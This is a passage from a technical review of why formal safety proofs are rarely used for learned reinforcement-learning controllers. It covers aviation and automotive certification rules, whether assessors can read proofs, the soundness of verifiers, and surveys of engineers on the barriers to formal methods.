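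Whether the proposal applies also depends on how much authority the AI has. EASA (2026), a paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific, describes Level 1 systems as helping a person who makes the decisions, Level 2 systems as acting automatically under human oversight, and Level 3 systems as operating with little or no human intervention. NPA 2025-07 covers Levels 1 and 2. A learned controller that moves an aircraft's control surfaces would be at least Level 2, and often Level 3.

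EASA told the trade publication Halldale that it is deliberately limiting how critical AI systems can be at first, and that it will not permit continuous learning in service. In the same article, *Navigating the Runway*, the head of training at a flight school says EASA expects no Level 2 approvals before 2035. His reading of the agency's plans may be too pessimistic, but it suggests how distant an approved learned controller can look to people in the industry.

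Public comments on the proposal closed in March 2026. As of September, EASA had not published its responses, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). A second proposal, which will apply the general requirements to each area of aviation, was planned for 2026 but had not appeared yet either.

EASA has begun to cover RL in its guidance, which comes before its regulations. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a draft third issue of its AI concept paper, extending it to RL and Level 3. The concept paper indicates what EASA is likely to expect of applicants but does not bind them. mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the draft's opening chapters, describes EASA as accepting that nobody can verify every behaviour of a learned system and aiming instead for "bounded and managed uncertainty". For systems with no human supervisor, the draft suggests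 an independent oversight system to do the supervisor's job. This resembles an override, so EASA may be moving towards the design that engineers already use.

### What EASA learned about formal methods

EASA has looked into formal proof for networks. In April 2023, EASA and Collins Aerospace reported on ForMuLA, a joint project on formal methods for learning assurance. Learning assurance is EASA's term for evidence that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process. EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA* describes the test case, a deep network that estimates how much longer a mechanical bearing in airborne equipment will last. Maintenance crews use the estimate on the ground.

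The project checked whether the network was stable and robust to small changes in its input, and whether it behaved as intended. It used statistical methods alongside the formal ones, for example to assess data quality. The two organisations concluded that formal methods can support several of the objectives in EASA's guidance, but that the tools needed further development before they could handle larger networks and inputs with many dimensions.

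The test case was an easy one for a regulator. The network doesn't control anything, it was trained with supervised learning, and a crew on the ground has time to question a bad estimate. As far as the project's summary describes them, its properties all concern the network alone and not a closed loop. The finding about scale is more than three years old, and the verification competitions have since shown large improvements in speed. Still, the project is direct evidence that EASA is willing to consider formal proof. Christensen and colleagues add that EASA's guidance already calls for verification against a formal specification, and for evidence that a network stays stable and robust throughout its operational design domain, the conditions it is meant for. A proof could supply some of that evidence, though as Bezzecchi and colleagues describe the guidance, developers can also rely on extensive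 testing.

### The FAA's approach

The FAA starts from individual applications. It expects developers to use existing rules where they work. For other cases, the FAA and the developer agree on special arrangements in documents called issue papers. The FAA's first principles include starting with less critical functions and approving only networks that have finished learning.

Bezzecchi and colleagues describe a case in which Collins wanted to replace a slow algorithm that recommends a cruising altitude with a small neural network. The function is DAL D because a pilot decides whether to follow the recommendation. Collins submitted a description of the network and its operating conditions, an account of the training data and process, and test results. The FAA approved an issue paper that explains how such evidence can satisfy the agency's requirements. The listed evidence does not include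 a formal proof, and there was little reason to provide one for an advisory function at DAL D.

The FAA has doubts about ED-324 because the draft concentrates on the development process and less on the finished network. It wants evidence about characteristics of the network itself, several of which assume that there is a known right answer:

| What the FAA wants to know | Does it suit an RL controller? |
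|---|---|
| How closely the output matches the expected output in the data | No, because the data contain no expected action |
| How large the error is likely to be on new inputs | Only if someone defines an error |
| Whether the data cover all valid inputs | Partly, because the policy affects which states it visits |
| How much the output changes when an input changes | Yes, and network verification can bound it |
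| How the network behaves inside and outside its intended conditions | Yes, and a proof can cover stated properties |

The FAA says it wants evidence about the finished product, and a proof about a trained network is evidence of that kind. The FAA's approach therefore seems to leave more room for formal methods than a process-based standard does. This is only an inference from the FAA's stated criteria, because no published issue paper shows the agency accepting a proof in place of tests for a learned controller.

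### Cars and chemical plants

Rules in other industries treat proofs and overrides differently.

| Rules | Formal proof | Independent safety function |
|---|---|---|
| DO-178C with DO-333 (aircraft software) | Optional, and can replace some tests and reviews | Not required by the software standard |
| ISO 26262 (electronics in road vehicles) | Recommended for the two highest risk grades | Not required, but can lower the demands on the main function |
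| UN Regulation 157 (automated lane keeping) | Not required | A fallback manoeuvre is required, but manufacturers choose the design |
| IEC 61511 (process industry) | Not required | Required in effect, unless the ordinary controls meet the standard too |

ISO 26262 rates each hazard from A to D, with D the most demanding. Engineers can split a grade D requirement between two components, and one option lets a carmaker develop a learned planner to normal quality standards if an override is developed to grade D. The carmaker has to show that the two are sufficiently independent, which could be impossible if they share a camera. Even so, carmakers have a clear incentive to add an override, while the standard only recommends a formal proof.

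ISO 26262 predates the current use of neural networks in cars. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers the safety of AI throughout its development and use. Under it, manufacturers build a safety argument and choose the evidence for it, which need not include formal proof. SAE International's *Verification and Validation of AI/ML-Based Systems in Ground Vehicles* (2026) refers engineers to ISO/PAS 8800 and reviews verification methods, but contains no mandatory requirements of its own. UN Regulation 157 relies on track tests, road tests and audits of the manufacturer's safety documents.

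In the United States, manufacturers certify their own cars against federal vehicle standards, and states such as California issue permits for driverless services. Waymo therefore did not have to wait for an equivalent of ED-324 before using RL, and no federal certification rule for software prevented it from using a formal proof.

In the process industry, IEC 61511 covers the safety instrumented systems that protect a plant, and CERN's engineers noted that it does not consider neural networks in them. The plant's ordinary control system does not have to meet the standard if it is separate enough that its faults cannot disable the safety systems. An engineer could therefore let a learned controller run a distillation column, with a conventional safety system in place to shut the column down.

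IEC 61508, the general standard behind IEC 61511, is more favourable to proofs. Its 2010 edition recommends formal proof of software at the middle safety levels and strongly recommends it at the highest. But neither standard requires engineers to prove anything about a learned controller if they keep it outside the safety system. The rules thus give process engineers a reason to use an override, though they don't forbid RL or proofs.

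### How much the rules explain

Certification is a serious obstacle to using learned controllers for critical functions in aircraft. Manufacturers have no published standard to follow for RL, and at DAL A or B they would have none even for supervised learning. But this obstacle applies to RL with or without a safety proof, because the draft excludes controllers based on how they were trained and how critical they are. Certification can therefore explain why learned controllers are rare in aircraft more easily than why the existing ones lack proofs.

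The rules may still discourage proofs indirectly. DO-333 lets a company recover part of the cost of a proof for ordinary software by doing fewer tests. The company cannot count on that saving for an RL controller, because no authority has said what a proof would replace. A manager might reasonably refuse to pay for one, even if the engineers could produce it.

An override does not automatically earn certification credit in aviation either. System-level guidance normally lets engineers assign a component a lower DAL if an independent component would also have to fail before an accident could happen. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA does not currently allow a reduction just because a learned component is part of a larger system. A manufacturer with a proved override would have to agree with EASA on how much credit it earns.

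The standard may also be missing because few companies have tried to certify RL controllers. Standards committees mostly write down methods that companies have already tried. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA wants ED-324 to reflect a wide range of industry practice and experience from real certification projects. If few companies have brought RL controllers to an authority, the committee has little experience to draw on, and the lack of a standard then gives companies a reason not to seek certification.

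EASA can set special conditions for a single project, and the FAA can agree an issue paper. An applicant could use either to offer a formal proof for a low-criticality RL controller, much as Collins did with test results for its altitude network. No published case shows an applicant trying this. In process plants, an independent safety system frees the main controller from most of these rules. RL controllers still rarely reach production there, so the main reasons must be something other than the rules.

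## Whether assessors can read a proof

Even where the rules allow a proof, an assessor has to decide whether to accept it. One objection is that proofs are not explainable to a regulator. In *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, a report by EASA and the Swiss company Daedalean, Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024) note that people use "explainability" in many different and sometimes conflicting senses. For a learned controller that comes with a proof, an assessor might want to understand:

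- why the network acted as it did;
- what the proof establishes, and on what assumptions;
- why anyone should trust the software that produced the proof.

A proof does not explain why a network acted as it did. Suppose a car brakes hard on an empty road and an investigator wants to know why. A theorem that the car never hits an obstacle would not help, because the verifier bounded the network's output over ranges of inputs without working out what in a particular image made the network brake. If an override commanded the braking, the investigator might find the cause in its log, such as a distance estimate that had dropped below 35 m.

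If a proof shows, for example, that a car always brakes in time, an assessor may not need to know how the network controls the braking. But the assessor then has to understand exactly what the theorem covers and trust the tool used to prove it.

### Judging a specification

Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, tested whether people can tell if a formal specification is right. They gave 62 people, some of whom already knew formal methods, rules for an agent playing capture-the-flag on a grid. The rules were written in signal temporal logic, a notation for how quantities may change over time. Participants judged whether the rules would keep the agent out of harm and let it complete its task.

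People tended to approve what they saw, so they did worse on invalid specifications than on valid ones. This is a serious problem for an assessor, whose main job is to catch the invalid ones. People also tended to be overconfident, particularly if they knew formal methods, and were about as confident when wrong as when right. Siu and colleagues conclude that their data do not support the belief that formal specifications are inherently readable enough for this kind of checking.

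### The Bosch study

In *A User Study for Evaluation of Formal Verification Results and their Explanation*, Kaleeswaran, Nordmann and colleagues (2023) studied engineers at Bosch, which makes car parts. In a survey of 41 engineers, 18 found formal notation hard to some degree and 14 found it easy. Even among the 11 who rated themselves experts, five found it hard and three found it easy. One safety engineer said of temporal logic that "often you just think you understood correctly".

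Thirteen engineers who knew some formal methods then took part in an experiment. They first read the output of a model checker, a program that searches a model of a system for behaviour that breaks a specification. The checker had found that meeting the requirements for the parts of a simple airbag system would not guarantee meeting the requirement for the whole system. The output was a long logical formula and a list of variable values at each step. The researchers had highlighted the conflicting parts of the formula, which a model checker would not do.

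Within fifteen days, the same engineers examined a similar fault in a real Bosch power-steering system. This time a program had turned the output into an explanation in near-English. The explanation listed the conflicting requirements and the components they belonged to, and showed that one steering channel was passive at a step where it should have been in control.

| Engineers out of 13 who | Raw output, airbag | Explained output, steering |
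|---|---|---|
| found the output easy to understand | 6 | 12 |
| identified all the conflicting specifications | 4 | 9 |
| identified at least some of them | 5 | 13 |
| did so and gave the correct reason for the conflict | 4 | 11 |
| did so and proposed a correct fix | 4 | 9 |
| felt confident that they understood the conflict | 6 | 13 |

The steering system was the harder task, so the improvement is probably not due to an easier example. But the study had no control group, and the engineers had already practised on the airbag system. They also knew that the researchers had developed the explanation method, which may have made their opinions more favourable.

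Only four of the 13 were inclined to use the method in their own projects, mostly because it did not fit their existing tools and processes. Readable output was therefore not enough to get the method adopted.

The experiment also differs from an assessor's task. Both outputs described a failed check, which comes with a sequence of events to follow, while an assessor usually receives a successful check, which has no such example. None of the 13 had to judge a safety case from another company. In the survey, a research engineer suggested that presenting one to an outside certification authority could be a further challenge unless its staff were experts in formal verification.

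### A proof laid out for auditors

Engineers at NASA and the software company Galois have tried to arrange a proof so that auditors can follow it. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (Scott, Perez and colleagues, 2025) describes their tool, CopilotVerifier. NASA engineers write monitors for experimental drones and rovers in a specialised language called Copilot, and a compiler translates them into C, a common language for embedded software. CopilotVerifier proves that each translated monitor raises the same alarms as the original.

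The example is a thermostat that turns the heating on when the average of the last five temperatures falls below 18°C and off when it rises above 21°C. The tool first proves that the two versions start in matching states, then that if they match at one time step, they match at the next. For this small program, the second part alone has 44 goals. Ten of them compare stored values, 30 check that the program never reads or writes outside its memory, and four concern the signals to the heater.

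An auditor would understand little of the solver's formulas for these goals, so CopilotVerifier can attach a plain description to each goal, such as that a stored temperature is the same in both versions. Engineers can then arrange the goals in a safety case. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides such a case into claims, evidence, and arguments that connect them. For the thermostat, the top claim is that the two versions behave identically, and the reader can trace it through smaller claims to individual formulas. A diagram of the case can also record the assumptions.

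The team built the tool in just under a year, and it found faults in the compiler. One translated function returned 1 instead of 0 for an input of 0. Monitors checked with the tool have flown on NASA drones, where they warned of dangerous mode changes, such as switching to autopilot without a GPS signal. The case for flying them also included random tests for crashes and measurements of time and memory use.

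Scott and colleagues have not yet shown that auditors will accept the evidence. They call this ongoing work and plan to improve the format with auditors' help. They add that safety-critical practice offers few examples of successful formal methods, despite the guidance in DO-333.

Auditors would also have to accept that the proof shows only that the C program matches the monitor, not that the monitor checks the right thing. CopilotVerifier itself has only 1,854 lines of code, but it relies on a compiler, a solver and a large library that models how compiled programs behave. By default, it checks that the monitor and the C program apply the same decimal arithmetic in the same order, without examining the results. It took under a second to verify a monitor for keeping drones clear of other aircraft, partly because it did not have to analyse the results of the monitor's divisions and square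 roots.

### One braking rule, two kinds of evidence

Suppose that a carmaker has to show that its car stops before a stationary obstacle. One engineer submits a theorem that a proof assistant has checked. It assumes that the brakes act within 0.5 s and then slow the car by at least 8 m/s²:

for every speed v up to 20 m/s and every distance d > 0.5v + v²/16, a car that is told to brake at distance d stops before the obstacle.

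Another engineer submits the results of 3,000 simulated emergency stops.

| Light | Speed | Stops | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overcast | 10 m/s | 1,200 | 0 |
| Overcast | 20 m/s | 1,500 | 0 |
| Low sun | 10 m/s | 250 | 0 |
| Low sun | 20 m/s | 50 | 0 |

Almost anyone can read the table of results, while reading the theorem takes some mathematics. But an assessor has to check much the same things before accepting either one.

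| What to check | For the theorem | For the test results |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Do the real brakes meet both assumptions? | Do the simulated brakes, roads and cameras behave like real ones? |
| Specification | Does the formula express the requirement? | Does the simulator count every contact as a collision? |
| Tool | Is the proof checker reliable, and does the car run the rule in the theorem? | Are the simulator and the program that counts collisions reliable? |
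| Coverage | Do the stated speeds and distances include all those in service? | Which conditions have few runs or none? |
| Representativeness | Not an issue within the stated range | Does the mix of runs match the emergencies that real cars meet? |

The theorem's specification is easy to get wrong. If the engineer had left out the 0.5v term and assumed that the brakes act instantly, the proof assistant would have accepted that theorem too. A real car at 20 m/s would then start braking 10 m too late and hit the obstacle at about 13 m/s. An assessor with the tendency to approve that Siu and colleagues observed could easily miss the error.

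The gap in the test results is harder to see. With no collisions in 3,000 stops, the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of 0.1% on the failure rate. But this limit applies only if real emergencies have the same mix of conditions as the tests. Fifty collision-free stops in low sun at 20 m/s rule out only a failure rate above about 6% in those conditions. If those conditions make up 10% of real emergencies, they alone could raise the overall failure rate to 0.6%, six times the limit.

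To judge the mix, an assessor would need data on when and where drivers brake hard, which the test report may not contain. EASA and Daedalean's development process includes an independent check that the data are complete and representative, but few assessors are likely to have the data or time to do this themselves. Neither user study asked participants to judge a test report, so the studies don't show that people evaluate tests any better than proofs. Assessors are more used to tests, which may make them more comfortable judging tests but no more accurate.

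### When the verifier is wrong

Under DO-178C, developers have to qualify a tool if it replaces or automates a required step and nobody checks its output. To do so, they give the authority evidence that the tool works reliably. Qualification matters for a verifier because a bug could make it report an unsafe network as safe. In 2017, Wagner, Mebsout and colleagues published a paper on qualifying a model checker for avionics. But neural network verifiers are newer, and their developers change them every year to make them faster.

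*SoundnessBench* (2024) is a set of test problems for finding unsound verifiers. Its networks have counterexamples that the usual attacks do not find, so a verifier that reports a proof for one of these problems must be wrong. It exposed bugs in three established tools: α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and the 2023 version of Marabou. Engineers had used Marabou to examine the collision-avoidance network that Collins flew. An assessor would ask about such a bug, though it doesn't show that the engineers' result was wrong.

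VNN-COMP 2025 included a version of these problems submitted by α,β-CROWN's own developers, and the 2026 contest added a second type of network. Such problems are useful because the organisers usually don't know the right answer to a contest problem. When tools disagree, the organisers accept that a property fails only if a tool supplies an input that violates it. If every tool wrongly reported a proof, nobody would notice. A tool needs 15 correct answers to make up for one detected error.

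Kaulen and colleagues counted five wrong or unsupported answers in 2025 from NeuralSAT (which came second), two from CORA, and none from α,β-CROWN. They also tried a rule that accepts counterexamples that fall short of breaking the specification by up to a millionth, because some counterexamples broke it on one computer but not on another. Under this rule, the counts rose to 17 for NeuralSAT and 20 for CORA, though some of the additional cases may be near misses rather than false proofs.

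A proof that assumes exact arithmetic may not apply to a neural network as it runs, because computers store most decimal numbers only approximately. This rounding means that the order of a calculation can change the result. In the 32-bit format that many networks use, 16,777,216 + 1 rounds back to 16,777,216. Subtracting 16,777,216 then gives 0, but subtracting it before adding the 1 gives 1. A graphics processor and an aircraft's computer may add the same terms in different orders. The differences are usually tiny, but they can matter if a property holds by a very small margin. Some verifiers, such as PyRAT, are designed to allow for rounding, and engineers can also prove a slightly stricter limit than they need.

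A tool that passes every problem in *SoundnessBench* could still have a bug that none of them reveals. The benchmark's networks are also fairly small, and its developers expect to update the problems as attacks improve. Confidence in a verifier therefore rests partly on testing, as does confidence in a thoroughly tested controller.

### Proofs that another program can check

Developers can avoid trusting the whole verifier by making it produce a certificate, a record of the proof that a separate and much simpler program can check. A counterexample can already be checked without trusting the verifier, because anyone can run the network on it, but a successful proof needs a longer record.

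The earlier network with two units had to keep its output y at or below 0.6. The verifier split the problem at x = 0 and found that y is 0 on one side and at most 0.5 on the other. The certificate would list the two cases and the inequalities that give each bound. The checker would confirm that the cases cover every allowed x and that each inequality follows from the network's weights. The checker doesn't need the complicated code that decides where to split, so a bug in that code could waste time but not get a false proof accepted. Developers would then need to qualify only the checker, which they would rarely have to change.

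Compiler researchers have long used a similar idea, having the compiler attach annotations to a program so that others can check its proof independently. For neural networks, Kaulen and colleagues call requiring certificates a longer-term goal for the competition. The checker can avoid its own rounding errors by using exact fractions, but someone still has to account for rounding in the network.

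A certificate for a large network may contain millions of cases, which a computer can check but nobody will read. The assessor can leave the cases to the computer and concentrate on the theorem and its assumptions. For the braking rule, the assessor would look for measurements of how quickly the brakes act and how hard they can slow the car.

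## What practitioners say in surveys and interviews

No published study seems to have asked engineers why they don't use formal safe RL. Researchers have, however, asked how engineers assure machine learning in safety-critical systems and what stops them from using formal methods on ordinary software.

### A preference for simulation and safety cages

The study closest to the question, *Safely Entering the Deep* (Borg, Englund and colleagues, 2019), comes from the Swedish car industry. It combined six workshops with a literature review and an online survey. Workshop participants discussed a camera system that detects animals on the road. The car may hit an animal the system misses, or be hit from behind if it brakes for an animal that isn't there.

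The workshop participants favoured a safety cage, an override that monitors the network's input. When the input looks unlike the training data, the cage switches control to conventional software with no learned parts. Carmakers already build physical safety cages into vehicles, and the researchers expected that a company could make a convincing safety case for the software version.

In July and August 2017, 49 practitioners answered a survey by Borg and colleagues. Twenty worked mainly on cars and 14 in aerospace. None considered themselves an expert in machine learning, and eight knew nothing about it. They rated five kinds of method for assuring learned systems. Simulated test cases were rated highest, with 18 practitioners calling them extremely promising and 12 moderately promising. Formal methods ranked in the middle, ahead of process guidelines and probabilistic methods. In the academic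 papers that Borg and colleagues reviewed, formal methods were more common than test-case design, with eight proposals compared with five.

The survey did not list safety cages as an option, so respondents did not compare them with formal methods. One architect raised a similar idea in a written comment, arguing that any self-driving car will have to stay within "guard rails". Practitioners also showed some interest in formal methods. Some workshop participants asked for a formal or semi-formal notation for safety requirements, and survey respondents who considered test specification an important problem tended to rate formal methods highly.

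*On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (Goseva-Popstojanova, Hood and colleagues, 2025) found similar habits among developers of autonomous systems. Simulation-based testing (20%), unit and integration testing (19%) and reviews (18%) were much more common answers than automated analysis of models (3%). Of those who gave the criticality of their application, 45% said a failure could be catastrophic or hazardous, so low stakes can't be the main reason for the difference.

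The survey had 110 respondents, 40% of them from the space industry. It appeared in 2025, but respondents answered it between April and June 2019. They described 58 autonomous components in detail, and only 12% of these, or about seven, used machine learning. The results therefore mostly describe how engineers check hand-written rules and planners.

Engineers may also rely on tests and overrides out of habit. The 124 safety practitioners surveyed for *System Safety Practice* (Gleirscher and Nyokabi, 2019) generally agreed that safety decisions depend mainly on expert opinion and the memory of earlier projects. Engineers who decide this way are likely to reuse the tests and overrides that worked last time, regardless of the merits of a formal proof. The respondents also agreed that current standards reach their limits in highly automated systems.

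### Accounts from RL and network projects

A few practitioners have written about RL or network verification directly. The IEEE Control Systems Society's *A Practitioner's Assessment of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Industrial Process Control Applications* states that a controller in a process plant needs to be offset-free (it settles exactly on its target) and nominally stable (it is stable if the plant behaves as modelled), as well as intelligent, consistent and flexible. It concludes that RL is unlikely to replace the usual feedback and predictive controllers, but may help to tune them or advise operators.

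This is one person's view, but it suggests that an engineer who requires nominal stability may see the lack of a guarantee as a reason not to use RL at all, rather than a reason to add an override. A proof might then help persuade that engineer to use RL in the plant.

*The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (2026) describes a real deployment at a testbed, the ETA Research Factory. The difficulties included incomplete measurements of the system's state, balancing several goals in the reward, and relying on simulated dynamics. Jang and colleagues blame the lack of deployment criteria for keeping RL out of production, but many of the problems at the research factory arose earlier, when the engineers formulated the task for RL. The incomplete measurements and simulated dynamics would also make it harder to prove the controller safe. The paper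 covers only one site, and according to it, commercial factories are likely to face further organisational and economic problems.

*Creating a Formally Verified Neural Network for Autonomous Navigation* (2024) reports that installing the verification tools, connecting them to the network and getting them to run took substantial effort. Most of the tools' examples were for networks that classify inputs, so they were little help with a network that outputs numbers. Better software could solve these problems, but it would help less with deciding which inputs the verified property should cover, since robustness around specific images gives no real guarantee for unseen ones.

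### Skills and tools

Studies of formal methods for ordinary software have larger samples. *Study on the Barriers to the Industrial Adoption of Formal Methods* (Davis, 2013), which the US Air Force Research Laboratory funded, covers the aerospace industry and presents interviews with 31 people at nine organisations, including Boeing, NASA and the FAA. Fourteen were experts in formal methods, nine were novices, and the rest used formal methods or managed people who did.

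An open question about barriers drew 120 comments. Education was the most common barrier, with 27 comments, followed by tools with 20 and the industrial environment, such as schedules, contracts and staff changes, with 16. Even so, 18 of the 31 respondents said their organisation had increased its use of formal methods over the previous five years, and only two said it had decreased.

Interviewees made 11 comments about certification. *Survey on the Barriers to the Industrial Adoption of Formal Methods*, a poster on the same study, records four complaints that formal methods earned no certification credit. DO-333, which lets developers replace some tests with proofs, was still new at the time. Some interviewees also wondered whether a certification based on formal analysis would stand up in court. Only one of the 31 interviewees worked for the FAA, so these comments mostly reflect applicants'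 views of certification.

Gleirscher and Marmsoler (2020), in *Formal Methods in Dependable Systems Engineering*, surveyed 216 practitioners and researchers in Europe and North America about their past use of formal methods, their intended use, and how difficult they found various obstacles. Respondents intended to use formal methods more than before, which Gleirscher and Marmsoler interpret as a sign that respondents found the methods useful. But respondents did not find them easy to use, and scalability, skills and education were among the main obstacles. The findings closely match those of a 1993 British survey, even though tools improved greatly in between, so better tools alone may not be enough.

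The most detailed recent study is *Toward Practical Deductive Verification* (Brugger, Denis and Müller, 2025), from ETH Zurich. The researchers interviewed 30 people who prove that programs meet their specifications, and analysed 29 of the interviews. Nineteen said the work takes a lot of expertise, 16 raised concerns about the speed of automated tools and 13 about the tools' immaturity. Fifteen found it hard to communicate with people who don't know verification.

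Twelve respondents raised the problem of keeping proofs up to date as the code changes. Retraining can change every weight in a network, so a proof about the network would have to be redone each time. An automatic verifier can do this without manual work, though it may find that the property no longer holds. A proof about an override doesn't have to be redone after retraining as long as the override stays the same.

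*Applying Formal Methods Tools to an Electronic Warfare Codebase (Experience report)* (2026) cites expert surveys in which the top barriers were again poor training and academic tools that nobody maintains professionally. It adds two barriers from the project it describes, incomplete documentation and tools that use different terms for the same things.

Companies that have adopted a formal tool can have a better experience. Chiari, Camilli and colleagues interviewed seven practitioners at firms that use Dezyne, including Philips and the chip-equipment maker ASML, for *Reality Check on Formal Methods in Industry* (2025). Engineers write control software in Dezyne's own language, and the tool checks it formally and translates it into ordinary code. The interviewees reported little disruption to their work and handled large systems by dividing them into components, but they found complex algorithms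 hard to express. One coauthor works for the company that makes Dezyne, and the sample did not include firms that had tried the tool and given up.

In the paper's example, Dezyne proves within seconds that a simplified cruise control never drives the throttle while the driver is pressing a pedal. But it treats the throttle controller as an external component, and the programmer has to make sure that the component behaves as its interface specifies. If a neural network replaced the throttle controller, Dezyne could still check the logic that switches the network on and off, but not the network itself.

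### When a proof is worth the cost

Even a team with the right skills and tools may decide against a proof. When Brugger and colleagues asked where verification is useful, 22 of the 29 said a key consideration was how critical the software is. Ten described the cost relative to the benefit as a barrier, and one called verification "ridiculously expensive". Thirteen recommended combining verification with other methods, such as testing, or had done so themselves. Collins similarly chose to prove properties of its override and not of the whole learned system.

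Proponents of formal methods also have to persuade whoever pays. Six of the ETH interviewees struggled to convince people outside the field that verification is valuable, and aerospace interviewees commented seven times that decision makers see no advantage over testing. Most of this evidence is second-hand, from engineers explaining other people's decisions. Only three of the 31 aerospace interviewees managed users of formal methods. The decision makers may have had good reasons that the engineers did not mention.

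Specialists in formal methods disagree about whether such methods are necessary. In June 2020, *The 2020 Expert Survey on Formal Methods* (Garavel, ter Beek and van de Pol, 2020) asked 170 prominent experts whether trustworthy systems can be designed without them, and 130 replied. About 38% answered "definitely" or "probably", and 62% "probably not" or "definitely not". Some of the disagreement came from how respondents interpreted the question. Those who had simple systems in mind tended to say "probably" and those thinking of complex ones "probably not", although they may have held the same opinion. The 38% is the more surprising figure, because the respondents had built their careers on formal methods.

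### The stated reasons compared

The table compares the main reasons. Participants in the study by Borg and colleagues discussed assuring neural networks by any method, while those in the other three studies discussed formal methods for software in general. A dash means that a reason was not among a study's main reported findings, not that participants rejected it.

| Reason | Borg and colleagues | Davis, comments out of 120 | Gleirscher and Marmsoler | Brugger and colleagues, people out of 29 | Recurs? |
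|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of skills or training | – | 27 | Main obstacle | 19 | Yes |
| Immature or awkward tools | Raised | 20 | Hard to use | 13 | Yes |
| Poor scaling or slow tools | Raised | 10 | Main obstacle | 16 | Yes |
| High cost or unclear benefit | – | 14 | – | 10 | Yes |
| Unclear requirements | Raised | 4 | – | 11 | Yes |
| Certification | Raised | 11 | – | – | Yes |
| Schedules, contracts and staff changes | – | 16 | – | – | No |
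| Keeping proofs up to date | – | – | – | 12 | No |

Skills, tools and cost are practical barriers that companies can reduce by training engineers and using better software. Davis concludes that a decision by senior leaders to use formal methods would overcome most of the non-technical barriers. Poor scaling is also partly a practical barrier, because faster tools can handle larger networks, but exponential growth in the worst case still limits what they can handle, whatever the budget.

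Unclear requirements can prevent verification even when engineers are trained in it, because training would not supply the missing definition of a pedestrian in pixels. Eleven ETH interviewees said that verification is feasible only with well-defined requirements, or of limited use without them. The problem is probably more common for learned controllers than this count suggests, because the interviewees mostly described work on algorithms, cryptography, security and systems code, where correct behaviour is often clearer. A team that can't write a specification may also never start a proof, and so has no verification project to describe. Perception engineers raised the problem much more often in the Swedish interviews about requirements.

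The table doesn't include the need for an accurate plant model, although this is one of the main obstacles to formal safe RL. People who verify ordinary software rarely face this problem, because a proof about a sorting program, for example, doesn't depend on how a physical system behaves. The closest equivalent in the ETH study is the difficulty of connecting verified code to unverified code, which eight interviewees raised. When the two are connected, the proof relies on unchecked assumptions about the unverified code.

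### Who answered, and when

None of these studies drew a random sample. Borg and colleagues invited people from their project's network and advertised in LinkedIn groups. Even if their 49 respondents had been a random sample, the estimate that 37% found simulated tests extremely promising would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. Davis chose people with a known interest in or experience with formal methods, and 11 of the 31 worked for her own employer, Rockwell Collins.

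In the ETH study, 21 of the 30 interviewees worked in universities or the public sector, and 17 had helped develop tools they used. Brugger and colleagues warn that such people may be too optimistic about verification. They may also pay more attention to problems that a better tool could solve. However, 27 of the 30 interviews covered industrial projects.

The samples probably under-represent people who think a proof is unnecessary, because an engineer who is satisfied with an override and has never considered a proof has little reason to answer a survey about formal methods. The counts also need careful interpretation, because interviewees chose what to discuss. If ten people discussed whether verification was worth the time and money, the other 19 may also have had concerns about this without mentioning them.

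Some of the answers are out of date. The Swedish survey took place in 2017, the year *Reluplex* appeared and three years before the first network verification competition, so few respondents can have used a modern verifier. Complaints about lack of skill may soon be out of date too. Eight of the ETH interviewees looked forward to AI that writes specifications and proofs, and the runner-up in the 2026 verification competition took two months to build with an AI programming agent. AI could make proofs much easier to produce, but someone still has to decide what the system should do, which one ETH interviewee already considered the bottleneck.

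Any conclusion about formal safe RL is therefore an inference from related work. The shortage of skills is probably worse there, because a team needs to know both RL and formal methods. Cost is harder to judge, because a shield may need less proof work than a large program but also needs a plant model. Direct evidence would require interviews with teams that deployed an RL controller and considered proving it safe. There may be few such teams, and some may not be free to talk. Goseva-Popstojanova and colleagues found that only 9% of their survey respondents worked on cars, compared with 33% in the group's earlier survey on software modelling. They suspect that carmakers' engineers were not legally allowed to discuss their autonomous systems.

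## Infeasible, unnecessary or merely late

The reasons engineers give for not using formal safe RL fit three broader explanations. It may be infeasible at the scale real systems need. It may be unnecessary, because it adds too little to overrides and testing to be worth using. Or it may merely be late, in which case companies will adopt it once the tools, standards and skills are in place.

### What each explanation predicts

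Formal safety proofs are most plausibly infeasible for a car that drives by camera, because nobody has equations for how a street turns into pixels, and more funding would not produce them. If obstacles like this are the main reason proofs are rare, proofs should appear where networks are small and the physics is well understood, as in cooling or drug dosing, but spread no further. Teams that attempt harder systems should keep failing because they lack the same models and specifications.

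The best evidence that proofs about networks are unnecessary is that engineers who knew how to do formal proofs, including those at Collins, chose to prove the override safe instead. An override is usually easier to prove safe, its proof still holds after the network is retrained, and it can catch mistakes that nobody thought to write a property about. If this explanation is right, we should see even small networks with good plant models go into service without proofs, while proved overrides become common. The exceptions should be systems whose fallback is unsafe or expensive to use, and those with no fallback at all.

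The case for delay is that the methods are young. Researchers first applied shields to RL in 2017, competitions for neural network verifiers began only in 2020, and aviation guidance on RL is probably years away. If delay is the explanation, adoption should also begin with systems that have small networks and good plant models, but it should then spread to harder systems and speed up as proofs become easier to produce.

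A learned cooling controller in daily use with a proof would count against the explanation that proofs are unnecessary, but it would fit the explanations that they are infeasible or merely late. No such controller seems to have appeared. CERN's cooling-tower network and Airbus's braking-distance network are about as easy as industrial cases get, but neither had entered service when its engineers described it, so they don't show that anyone judged a proof unnecessary.

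### A proof that saved building a railway line

Formal methods for ordinary software are older, and their history gives some idea of how long adoption takes. In 1969 C. A. R. Hoare described how to prove that a program gives the required results whenever its inputs meet stated conditions. Thirteen years later, French engineers began to apply his method to a railway.

*An International Survey of Industrial Applications of Formal Methods* (Craigen, Gerhart and Ralston, 1993) reports on interviews with the engineers of SACEM, a computerised protection system for Line A of the RER, the Paris regional network. Line A was the city's most overloaded line. With trains 2 minutes 30 seconds apart, it could run 24 an hour. Reducing the gap to 2 minutes would allow 30 an hour and avoid the need for another line, but it required SACEM.

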